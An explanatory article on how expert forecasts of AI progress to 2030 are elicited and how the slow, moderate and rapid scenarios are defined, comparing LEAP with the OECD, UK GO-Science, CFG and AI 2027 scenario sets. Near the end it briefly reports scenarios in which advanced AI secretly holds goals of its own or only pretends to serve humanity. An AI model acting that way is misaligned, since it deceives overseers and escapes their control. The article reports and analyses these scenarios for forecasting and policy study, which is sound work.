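# Expert forecasts of AI progress by 2030: how scenarios are defined and forecasts are elicited

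## What it means to elicit a forecast of AI progress

To estimate how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will be in 2030, researchers ask AI scientists, economists, forecasters with a good record, and the general public what they expect. Elicitation means collecting these beliefs as numbers through a fixed procedure. Numbers matter because a remark such as "AI will soon do serious mathematics" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong, and two people who make it may expect quite different things.

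A question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows what eliciting a forecast involves. LEAP is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began in June 2025. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In the first round, participants forecast "the highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model on FrontierMath". FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The research organization Epoch AI developed it and keeps nearly all the problems private.

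*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reprints the question with the background that participants saw. The outcome is narrower than the wording suggests, because it counts only the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from advanced undergraduate level to specialist research. It excludes a harder Tier 4, which Epoch AI was then adding. Participants gave forecasts for 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so a forecast "for 2030" is about the best score reached by the end of 2030. Participants also saw the latest known score as a baseline, which was the 19% that OpenAI's o4-mini model had reached by April 2025.

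Baselines can mislead forecasters. In a later round, participants forecasting the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI saw a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose revised version implies about 4.1%. A forecaster who expected use to quadruple would have answered 8% from the first figure and 16% from the second.

Most of the FrontierMath question is resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding which answer turned out to be right. FRI will use the score that Epoch AI reports. If no credible report exists, FRI will decide with at least three outside experts, and it may adjust or disqualify a score if a model trained on the test problems. If Epoch AI changes the problems, FRI will commission a test on the April 2025 version.

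That last case has already arisen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that on 12 June 2026 the organization corrected 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed five more. Scores on the new version are higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so they do not measure quite what participants forecast. Read literally, the rules require FRI to use the old version, errors included, where a model could presumably lose points for correct work. The rules do at least cover this case, whereas Murphy and colleagues had to drop another question, on AI in school lessons, because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

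### The form of the answer

LEAP's organizers ask for the probability of events that either happen or do not, such as AI solving, or substantially assisting in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. When several outcomes exclude one another, such as slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, participants divide 100% among them.

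For a quantity, such as a test score, researchers usually ask for quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with a stated probability. LEAP typically uses probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. For the question about work hours in 2030, the median expert answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gave those answers would see a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%, a 50% chance that it will be below 18%, and a 25% chance that it will exceed 28%. The gap between the lowest and highest values shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single best guess would not show.

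LEAP collects only three quantiles from each person, so someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will assist with nearly all work cannot report that. Murphy and colleagues estimate the rest of each person's distribution by fitting a smooth curve to the three numbers, and they warn that the results may be less reliable at the extremes.

The remaining form is the point estimate, a single number. LEAP's organizers used it to ask what percentage of the panel's experts will agree, by the end of 2030, that hallucination (confident but false output) is a serious limitation of the best AI systems. A point estimate is quick to give but ambiguous unless the forecaster knows which kind of "best guess" to report. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance that the figure will be 20% and a 40% chance that it will be 90%. The median is then 20%, while the mean is 48%, a value the forecaster does not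 expect at all. FRI scores point estimates by their squared error, so the mean is the better answer.

### Two ways of asking about time

Many questions about AI concern when something will happen. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster gives to the event happening by year t. Researchers can fix the year t and ask for F(t) ("How likely is it by 2035?"), or fix a probability p and ask for the year in which F(t) reaches p ("By what year is it 50% likely?").

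In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used two types of question in surveys of AI researchers. They asked half the respondents how likely an event was by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A perfectly consistent person's answers to both would lie on the same curve, but the fixed-year questions produced systematically later forecasts.

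Asking for the year when an event reaches a fixed probability creates a further difficulty, because some people think the event may never happen. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked respondents for the years by which they thought "high-level machine intelligence" would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, meaning machines able to do most human professions. Respondents could also tick a box marked "never". At the 90% level 16.5% of them did, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. The median for that level, 2075, therefore describes only the people who expected the probability to reach 90% at some point, and it would have been later if the others had been counted.

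In spring 2026, LEAP's organizers asked participants about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Participants estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this agreement, assuming it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median expert answers of 80% and 2050.

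For a forecaster who gave exactly those two answers, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The median expert also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. The year by which AGI is as likely as not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, though the second number is easily misread as putting it at 2050.

### Capability, adoption and impact

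A FrontierMath score measures capability (what a system can do). It does not measure adoption (how much people use such systems and for what) or impact (the effects on jobs, growth or safety).

A technology can work and still be little used, as robotaxis were in spring 2025. Waymo's cars already carried paying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, but LEAP's organizers estimated that the cars provided only about 36,000 of the 13.6 million ride-hailing trips Americans took each day, or 0.27%. A forecaster could expect the technology to improve quickly and still predict a small share for 2030, because of regulation, cost or the time it takes to build a fleet.

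LEAP's questions cover all three, as well as the inputs to AI development:

| Kind of question | Example from LEAP | Baseline shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Share of US electricity used to train and run AI | 1.0% |
| Capability | Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 19% |
| Adoption | Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% |
| Impact | Change in the number of jobs in selected US white-collar occupations | +1.61% in the latest year |

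Surveys about when machines will match people are mostly about capability, even when they sound like forecasts of the job market. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and "full automation of labor", the point at which machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Specialists can miss this too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organization RAND, carefully distinguishes capability, deployment and the transformation of society. But it describes the same survey's full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, a reading the instruction rules out. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, and we can't tell how many from the published numbers.

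The distinction between what AI will be able to do and how far it will spread through the economy matters most for economic forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out that any such forecast is a joint forecast of both. Two economists may predict the same ordinary growth in 2030, one expecting AI to stall and the other expecting very capable AI that companies take decades to absorb. Karger and colleagues also treat the choice of policy as a separate question, since people who agree on the likely effects can still disagree about what governments should do.

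### Forecasts with and without an assumption

One way to tell those two economists apart is to ask both for a forecast that assumes the same level of AI capability. A forecast that assumes a stated event or scenario occurs is called conditional. An unconditional forecast accounts for every possible course of events.

A commuter might put the chance of being late for work tomorrow at 80% if it snows and 10% if it doesn't. These are conditional forecasts. If the chance of snow is 10%, the unconditional forecast is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. The commuter can expect to be on time and still expect to be late if it snows. In the same way, an economist can forecast near-normal growth overall and much faster growth if AI advances rapidly, provided that rapid progress seems unlikely enough.

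Researchers can also use this arithmetic to check the answers. The commuter's overall figure has to lie between 10% and 80%, so anyone who put it at 5% would have made a mistake somewhere. Karger and colleagues ran such checks and let participants revise forecasts that failed. But these checks cannot establish that a conditional forecast is right. If it does not snow, researchers have no outcome against which to test the 80% forecast.

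Some forecasts look unconditional but depend on an assumption respondents were told to make. For questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", as did Grace and colleagues. The dates they report therefore exclude any chance respondents saw of a war or other catastrophe halting research.

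### A short history of the surveys

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. A few polls followed much later, mostly at conferences. One had only 21 respondents and another had 35.

Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, seeking a larger and more varied group than earlier surveys had, with questions similar enough to allow comparison. They invited about 550 people from four groups: two sets of conference participants, a Greek professional association, and a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of these, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that equals or outperforms a typical person in most professions, would exist by 2040. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified what they meant by "most"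 professions.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed a more clearly defined population, people who had recently published at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last survey drew 2,778 responses. Grace and colleagues tried to deal with the effects of wording by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. They also asked about concrete milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, as well as the broad question about human-level machines.

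AI researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to compare subject knowledge with forecasting skill. The tournament included some short-term questions, and the institute published the first accuracy results in September 2025.

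LEAP, already under way by then, was designed to fix several weaknesses of earlier surveys: narrow samples, one-off timing, loosely worded questions, dates too distant to check, and respondents with little time or incentive to answer carefully. Its designers recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and planned monthly rounds for at least three years. Because the same people stay on the panel, a change in the results can reflect changed opinions rather than different respondents. The first repeated question was how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 that of a century, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months.

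For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for unconditional forecasts of the US economy, forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the probability of each scenario. From these answers they could estimate how much of the disagreement about growth or employment came from different views of AI progress and how much from different views of its economic effects. This design takes much more of participants' time. They needed eight hours on average, while the median expert in LEAP's first three rounds spent 44 minutes on each survey.

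## The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030

Forecasts of "rapid" AI progress are comparable only if forecasters mean roughly the same thing by "rapid". For LEAP's first round, Murphy and colleagues therefore wrote three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030, and Karger and colleagues used almost the same text in their economic survey. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid scenario, it can compete with and surpass the best human minds and workers.

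The descriptions consist mostly of examples. Sorted by type of work, the thresholds are:

| Type of work | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; new, workable solutions to hard problems are rare | Autonomous labs with human assistants make rapid advances, such as better solar cells, but no revolutionary inventions | Autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and create game-changing technologies |
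| Freelance software | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Could replace nearly all of a company's human team | No human can outperform AI; the same holds for paralegals and administrative staff |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy human rewriting | A 100,000-word novel that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | A novel of Pulitzer or Booker Prize quality, and a film adaptation |
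| Music | A 3-minute song that people, judging blind, rate equal to a major-label release | A 5-minute song equal to the labels' best | An album equal to the Grammy Album of the Year |
| Personal and business tasks | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour, done as well as a competent assistant; plans and books a week's family vacation | Also changes bookings at the last minute; runs business projects lasting several days | Negotiates book and film contracts; runs a publisher or studio as well as a highly competent CEO |
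| Driving | No Level 5 car | Level 5 robotaxis | Level 5 robotaxis that are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can also go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional human guidance | Do this in any US home without guidance, as fast and reliably as most people | Do this in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people, and fix the plumbing |
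| Factory robots | Specific, repetitive, precise tasks | Switch tasks without extensive reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including those needing the most dexterity |

A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled person could reasonably manage. It may stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road. A car that drives without human help but only in limited areas or conditions, such as certain cities or good weather, is Level 4.

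The gap between scenarios varies a good deal by field. In software, the slow scenario has AI doing half of the jobs that take 8 working hours, while the moderate scenario has it doing almost all of those that take 40. In music, even the slow threshold is demanding. In driving, any improvement on 2025 short of Level 5 fits the slow scenario.

### When a capability counts as achieved

Both surveys gave participants the same basic rule that a capability counts once some inexpensive, reliable AI system has it. One system may write songs while another loads the dishwasher, but in the rapid scenario a single agent writes a novel, adapts it for film and negotiates the contracts.

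"Inexpensively" means that the computation costs no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". It is unclear whether this means the time the professional would need or the time the AI takes. Suppose a programmer who earns $50 an hour needs 8 hours for a job that an AI system finishes in 30 minutes. The limit on computation is $400 if the programmer's time counts, or $25 if the AI's does. The first reading makes more sense, since under the second a faster system would have a tighter budget. The rule also covers only computation, so read literally, it would let a household robot count as inexpensive no matter how much the machine itself cost.

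"Reliably" depends on the context, but usually means at least as reliably as people who did the same task professionally in 2025. A system that succeeds only once in several tries does not qualify. This definition is hard to reconcile with the household robot in the slow scenario, which is slower than most people and sometimes needs their help. Presumably participants should follow the specific example where it conflicts with the general definition.

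A scenario can hold even if nobody uses the AI. The instructions mention regulation, social norms and slow integration as reasons why capable systems might go unused. Evidence about markets is therefore of limited help in choosing a scenario. For instance, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. These findings concern adoption rather than capability.

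However, the scenario texts describe more than capability. In the slow one, writers "enjoy a small productivity boost", which requires them to use AI, and in the moderate one, people still run the boardrooms. The two surveys also word the final question differently. The LEAP panel will choose the scenario that best matches "the level of AI capabilities progress to date", while Karger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a panel choosing the one that best matches "the world as it is then". If AI in 2030 is very capable but little used, a panelist could reasonably answer the two questions differently, despite the instruction to consider only capability.

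### What "best matching" allows

The researchers did not expect AI to reach all of a scenario's thresholds at the same time. In their instructions, they note that some abilities may advance slowly and others quickly, and ask for the scenario that fits best overall. FRI plans to ask the LEAP panel, or a similar one, to make that choice in December 2030. The panel could choose "moderate" even if no car had reached Level 5. Participants are forecasting the panel's answers, though what their percentages mean is disputed.

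Every outcome counts toward the scenario it matches best, even if it falls between two scenarios or outside the range they cover. The best match would be "slow" if AI had stopped improving in 2025, even though AI would have missed many of that scenario's thresholds, and "rapid" if AI went far beyond the best human minds.

The surveys do not define the boundaries between scenarios. Considering only the length of software jobs AI can handle, the slow scenario specifies 8 hours and the moderate one 40. The arithmetic midpoint is 24 hours. But AI's abilities on this measure have grown by repeated doubling, and someone who thinks in doublings would put the midpoint at about 18 hours, the square root of 8 × 40. An AI system that could handle 20-hour jobs would be closer to "slow" by the first method and closer to "moderate" by the second.

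### AI in late 2026 measured against the scenarios

The clearest evidence comes from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. In August 2025 the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate was 2 hours and 17 minutes, a figure Karger and colleagues used in a quiz for their participants. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for the leading model in January 2026 and about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6.

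Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours is above the slow scenario's 8, but the estimate is rough. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 5 to 28 hours. The growth rate is much more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

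A 50% success rate is also different from handling half of all jobs. Suppose that, out of ten 8-hour jobs, one AI system always completes the same five and always fails the others, while a second system completes each of the ten on half of its attempts. Both have a 50% success rate, but only the first clearly meets the slow threshold, because a capability has to be about as reliable as a professional.

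Even so, AI has probably passed the slow scenario's threshold for software by now. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), states its general result in its title. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially on a set of tasks that now includes much longer ones.

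The moderate threshold is much harder to reach. In January 2026, Cotra gave about a 20% chance that the 50% time horizon would exceed 40 hours, or five working days, by the end of the year. By March she considered her January forecasts much too conservative. But a model with a 40-hour horizon would still fail half its attempts at five-day tasks, whereas AI in the moderate scenario can do almost all of them.

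Other freelance work lags behind software. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators count a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, the 240 projects came from Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together they were worth over $144,000, or about $600 each.

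When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The model worked within a budget of $150 per project, so cost was not the main obstacle. Companies have released stronger models since, so the current figure may well be higher.

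The slow scenario has no threshold for freelance work in general, so the 15.8% result does not show that AI falls short of that scenario. It does raise a doubt about measuring AI's ability by the hours a task takes people, because AI did no worse on projects in this index that took people longer. AI can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours. "Half of the 8-hour jobs" is a sensible threshold for software, but it would be much less informative for a design studio's work.

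Office work shows how much the reliability rule matters, because a manager can't do much with a partly acceptable report, particularly without knowing which parts fall short. The best agent in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. However, none of the six models judged in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

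The evidence on research is mixed. Newsroom America describes a METR study from earlier in November which found that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would go well beyond the slow scenario, where AI reviews literature, cleans data and frees up researchers' time. Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is strongest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of research, including choosing what to work on.

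Novels are harder to assign to a scenario, because the slow and moderate scenarios differ in how much editing the manuscript needs, which takes an experienced editor to judge. Shorter creative tasks are a poor guide. Karger and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2022 to early 2025 that found no significant difference between AI and people in the creativity of their ideas, but those studies asked for things like new uses for everyday objects, which takes a different skill from keeping a plot consistent for 100,000 words. A panelist who had not read a recent AI novel would have very little evidence to judge by.

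Progress in self-driving still fits the slow scenario. Waymo's robotaxis were already Level 4 when LEAP began, and expanding to more cities does not make them Level 5. A company could replace most taxi drivers in large American cities without meeting the moderate threshold, so the economic effects may arrive before the threshold is met. In September 2026, *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* in The Irish Times reported Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run.

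Household robots are probably furthest behind. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect robots able to do various household chores until mid-2032. That would be too late even for the slow scenario, though the comparison depends on how well the robots have to perform. A robot that slowly loads one familiar dishwasher, with occasional help, is much easier to build than one that reliably does the housework. In a separate question, Karger and colleagues asked about something closer to the second kind. The robot would have to be on sale by the end of 2030 and able to do at least four of five chores, including laundry and cooking basic meals, as well as the median person and in more than 99% of attempts.

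Overall, "slow" is the best match for late 2026, but not by a wide margin. Karger and colleagues list five indicators behind the scenarios: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose a panelist thinks AI has reached the moderate level in research and problem-solving and the slow level in the other three. If slow is scored as 1 and moderate as 2, the average with equal weights is 1.4, which is closer to slow. If research and problem-solving get 60% of the weight, the average is 1.6, which is closer to moderate. Two panelists who agree on the level of every indicator could therefore choose different scenarios because they weight the indicators differently.

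Karger and colleagues asked participants to divide 100 points among the indicators by their importance for the economy. But neither survey specifies which weights people should use when they choose a scenario, and the panel will face the same problem in 2030.

### Does the slow scenario assume too much?

Bouchard's main objection is that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI does much of the work of software engineers, customer service staff, musicians and travel agents, which Bouchard considers "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". None of the three scenarios fits the view of someone who expected AI to stay roughly as it was in 2025. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI stagnates or makes only modest, incremental progress.

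The worry is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward whatever a question presents. If even the slow scenario includes hit-quality songs and robots that unload the dishwasher, respondents may treat that much progress as a safe minimum. They might then give more weight to the moderate and rapid scenarios than they otherwise would.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied in the comments in a personal capacity. Murphy argued that "best matching" already covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. Some had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. More scenarios would also make the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tested a version with a section on current abilities, but such additions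 also lengthen the survey. LEAP also has many other questions on which a skeptic can give a low forecast.

Murphy conceded that the published results should have included the words "best matching". The omission was serious because LEAP's report described the slow scenario as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels, with few improvements in capabilities". Readers would have thought that the survey did offer stagnation as an option.

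Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, also defended the question. Tereick thought that most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025, and that respondents' answers did not suggest they found it an implausibly high minimum. But Tereick agreed that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped.

Evidence from 2026 counts against part of Bouchard's case. AI has probably passed the slow scenario's threshold for software, yet none of the models Hong tested met the standard expected of an Epoch AI employee. A system can evidently do a large share of day-long programming jobs and still be far from AGI. Bouchard thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress for a minimum, but in software that progress took months, and four years of the forecast period remain.

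On the other hand, the panelists who thought AI had achieved the slow scenario in 2025 were too early. The longest time horizon that August was a little over 2 hours, short of the 8-hour threshold, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index that autumn failed more than 97% of projects. Bouchard was right that the scenario required real progress, and some of it, especially in household robots, may still not have happened.

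Murphy's point about "best matching" explains how a panelist in 2030 should classify a stagnant world, but people can understand that instruction and still be anchored by the examples that follow it. Tereick's reading of the answers cannot settle the matter, because anchoring might have shaped those answers. Later progress in AI cannot show what respondents would have said in 2025 if they had seen a different list. To test for anchoring, researchers would have to give a random half of respondents a fourth option, such as "little or no progress since 2025", and compare the two groups.

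A fourth option would also make the answers more informative, because someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects it to get almost halfway to the moderate scenario currently both choose "slow". The distinction matters most when economists forecast growth assuming slow progress. The slow scenario they read describes AI that can do half of all day-long programming jobs, and a stalled AI might have quite different effects.

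## Other ways of writing scenarios of AI progress

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly high-income countries, groups its scenarios into four classes of outcome: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI that drew on over 100 experts, includes a shorter version of these scenarios.

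Other teams have varied more than the pace of progress. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contains five scenarios that also differ in how widely people use AI, how well nations cooperate, and other factors. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. They vary in the speed of progress (fast or gradual) and in whether AI development is centralized under one dominant developer or decentralized among several. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a single detailed story with a choice of two endings.

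The four sets of scenarios below would be hard to use in a survey. Forecasters can divide 100% among scenarios only if every possible outcome belongs to exactly one of them. LEAP's "best matching" rule ensures this. Without such a rule, the correct percentages could add up to more than 100% if scenarios overlap, or to less if they leave gaps. None of the sets covers every possible outcome, and none of the teams gave its scenarios probabilities.

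| Scenarios by | What varies | Do they exclude one another? | AI in the fastest scenario | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | AI's abilities in 2030 | Mostly, but a rapid advance followed by a plateau fits more than one | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030, but mostly lags at physical ones | Planning |
| GO-Science | AI's abilities and five other factors | No | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Planning |
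| CFG | Speed and concentration of AI development | Mostly, but some share the same early years | Can fully automate a wide range of desk jobs by early 2028, and improves from there | Planning |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The ending | The two endings do | Becomes superhuman in 2027 | Prediction |

### The OECD's four classes

Hobbs and colleagues based their scenarios on a review of the research literature, interviews with nine experts and extrapolated trends. They describe AI in each scenario using the OECD's scores for nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 still score 2 or 3. If it accelerates, they score 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that concern robots and physical work.

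The trend estimates are more concrete. For software, Hobbs and colleagues use METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. If progress stalls, they assume the horizon doubles once more after 2025 and stops at 4 hours. If it keeps doubling at the same rate, it reaches 24 days by mid-2030. These are apparently 24-hour days, since a 2-hour horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about 570 hours by then, or 14 working weeks.

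For accelerating progress, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. This can only hold for a few years. If the first doubling takes 7 months, infinitely many doublings would take 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 70 months, and AI could do tasks of unlimited length in 2031. For mid-2030, they report only that the task length is more than a month.

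Bengio and colleagues consulted experts, who expected abilities in line with slowing or continuing progress but thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. They also give a historical example of each path. The speed of passenger aircraft stopped rising around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after a golden era, computer chips improved at a steady rate for five decades, and progress in DNA sequencing accelerated. These examples show that a technology can follow any of the paths, but not how often technologies do, so they are little help in estimating probabilities.

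Each class pairs a level of ability in 2030 with a path to it, but AI could follow that path and reach a different level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. That plateau would be far above the level they describe for a stall. Even a stall that began today would not match their description, because the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already about three times the 4 hours they assumed. Researchers could still use the four classes in a survey if they told forecasters to consider only AI's abilities in 2030 and choose the closest match.

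### Combining several uncertainties

GO-Science and CFG both used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values and examine the combinations. They discard the combinations that make little sense and turn some of the others into stories.

GO-Science created its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of over 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extreme values each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the team reviewed the evidence again, held workshops and rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI's abilities, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

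Two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same low score for AI's abilities but differ in many other ways. In Slow Burn, defenses generally keep pace with AI-enabled attacks, and job losses are limited to certain roles and sectors. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best, and attackers usually have the advantage. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another, so it makes little sense to ask which of the five will happen.

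No scenario in the UK set allows for a stall in AI progress. Even the lowest score for AI's abilities describes systems "substantially more capable than those available today". Bouchard's complaint about LEAP therefore applies more strongly here, because GO-Science has no rule that assigns a stalled world to the nearest scenario.

The fastest UK scenario, Take-Off, combines rapid AI progress with a loss of control. From 2029, the leading AI systems compress decades of scientific breakthroughs into years. They learn continuously, rarely make errors and can pursue goals over any length of time. They also secretly have goals of their own, while the US and China are in an arms race and unemployment is above recession levels. No other scenario has such capable AI, so if a policy fails when a government department tests it against Take-Off, the department can't easily tell whether the speed of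 progress or the loss of control made it fail.

CFG's fastest scenario also describes a take-off, but it separates those two problems. By early 2027, AI agents draft contracts, tax filings and legal opinions, often better than junior professionals, and a year later they can take over many desk jobs completely. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which self-improving AI brings material abundance and one in which it has only pretended to serve humanity.

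To build its scenarios, CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team ruled many out by looking at two or three questions at a time. For example, it considered a state-backed arms race between the US and China unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research. That judgment alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, so if it is wrong, the scenarios would miss many possible outcomes.

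The team arranged what was left into about ten stories and revised them using comments from 20 experts. At first it assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some feedback suggested a long standoff instead, and the published scenario has one ending of each kind.

CFG also dropped some combinations for reasons other than likelihood. It left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. The frequency of cyberattacks in the stories is therefore not evidence that they are probable.

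### Planning without probabilities

GO-Science treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its project. CFG considered adding them but decided it was more useful for policymakers to explore each possibility. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible and would have serious consequences, rather than debate precise probabilities. They compare this to how defense planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

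This is reasonable advice about which scenarios to consider, but it does not settle how much to spend on them. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if something like Take-Off happened, but would otherwise achieve nothing. On average, it pays for itself only if the probability is above 5%. Planners therefore need to know whether the probability is more like 1% or 10%, though not whether it is 10% or 30%. They cannot get this from a list of plausible scenarios, but a survey such as LEAP can at least give them the opinions of informed people.

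### A single detailed story

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their goal in *AI 2027* as "predictive accuracy". They wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, and when they reached the end they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (a form of war game) and comments from over 100 people. In the story, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable AI agents, and AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Lifland, a co-author, explains in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team saw a lack of good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

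The team's organization, the AI Futures Project, has since used the same format for a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

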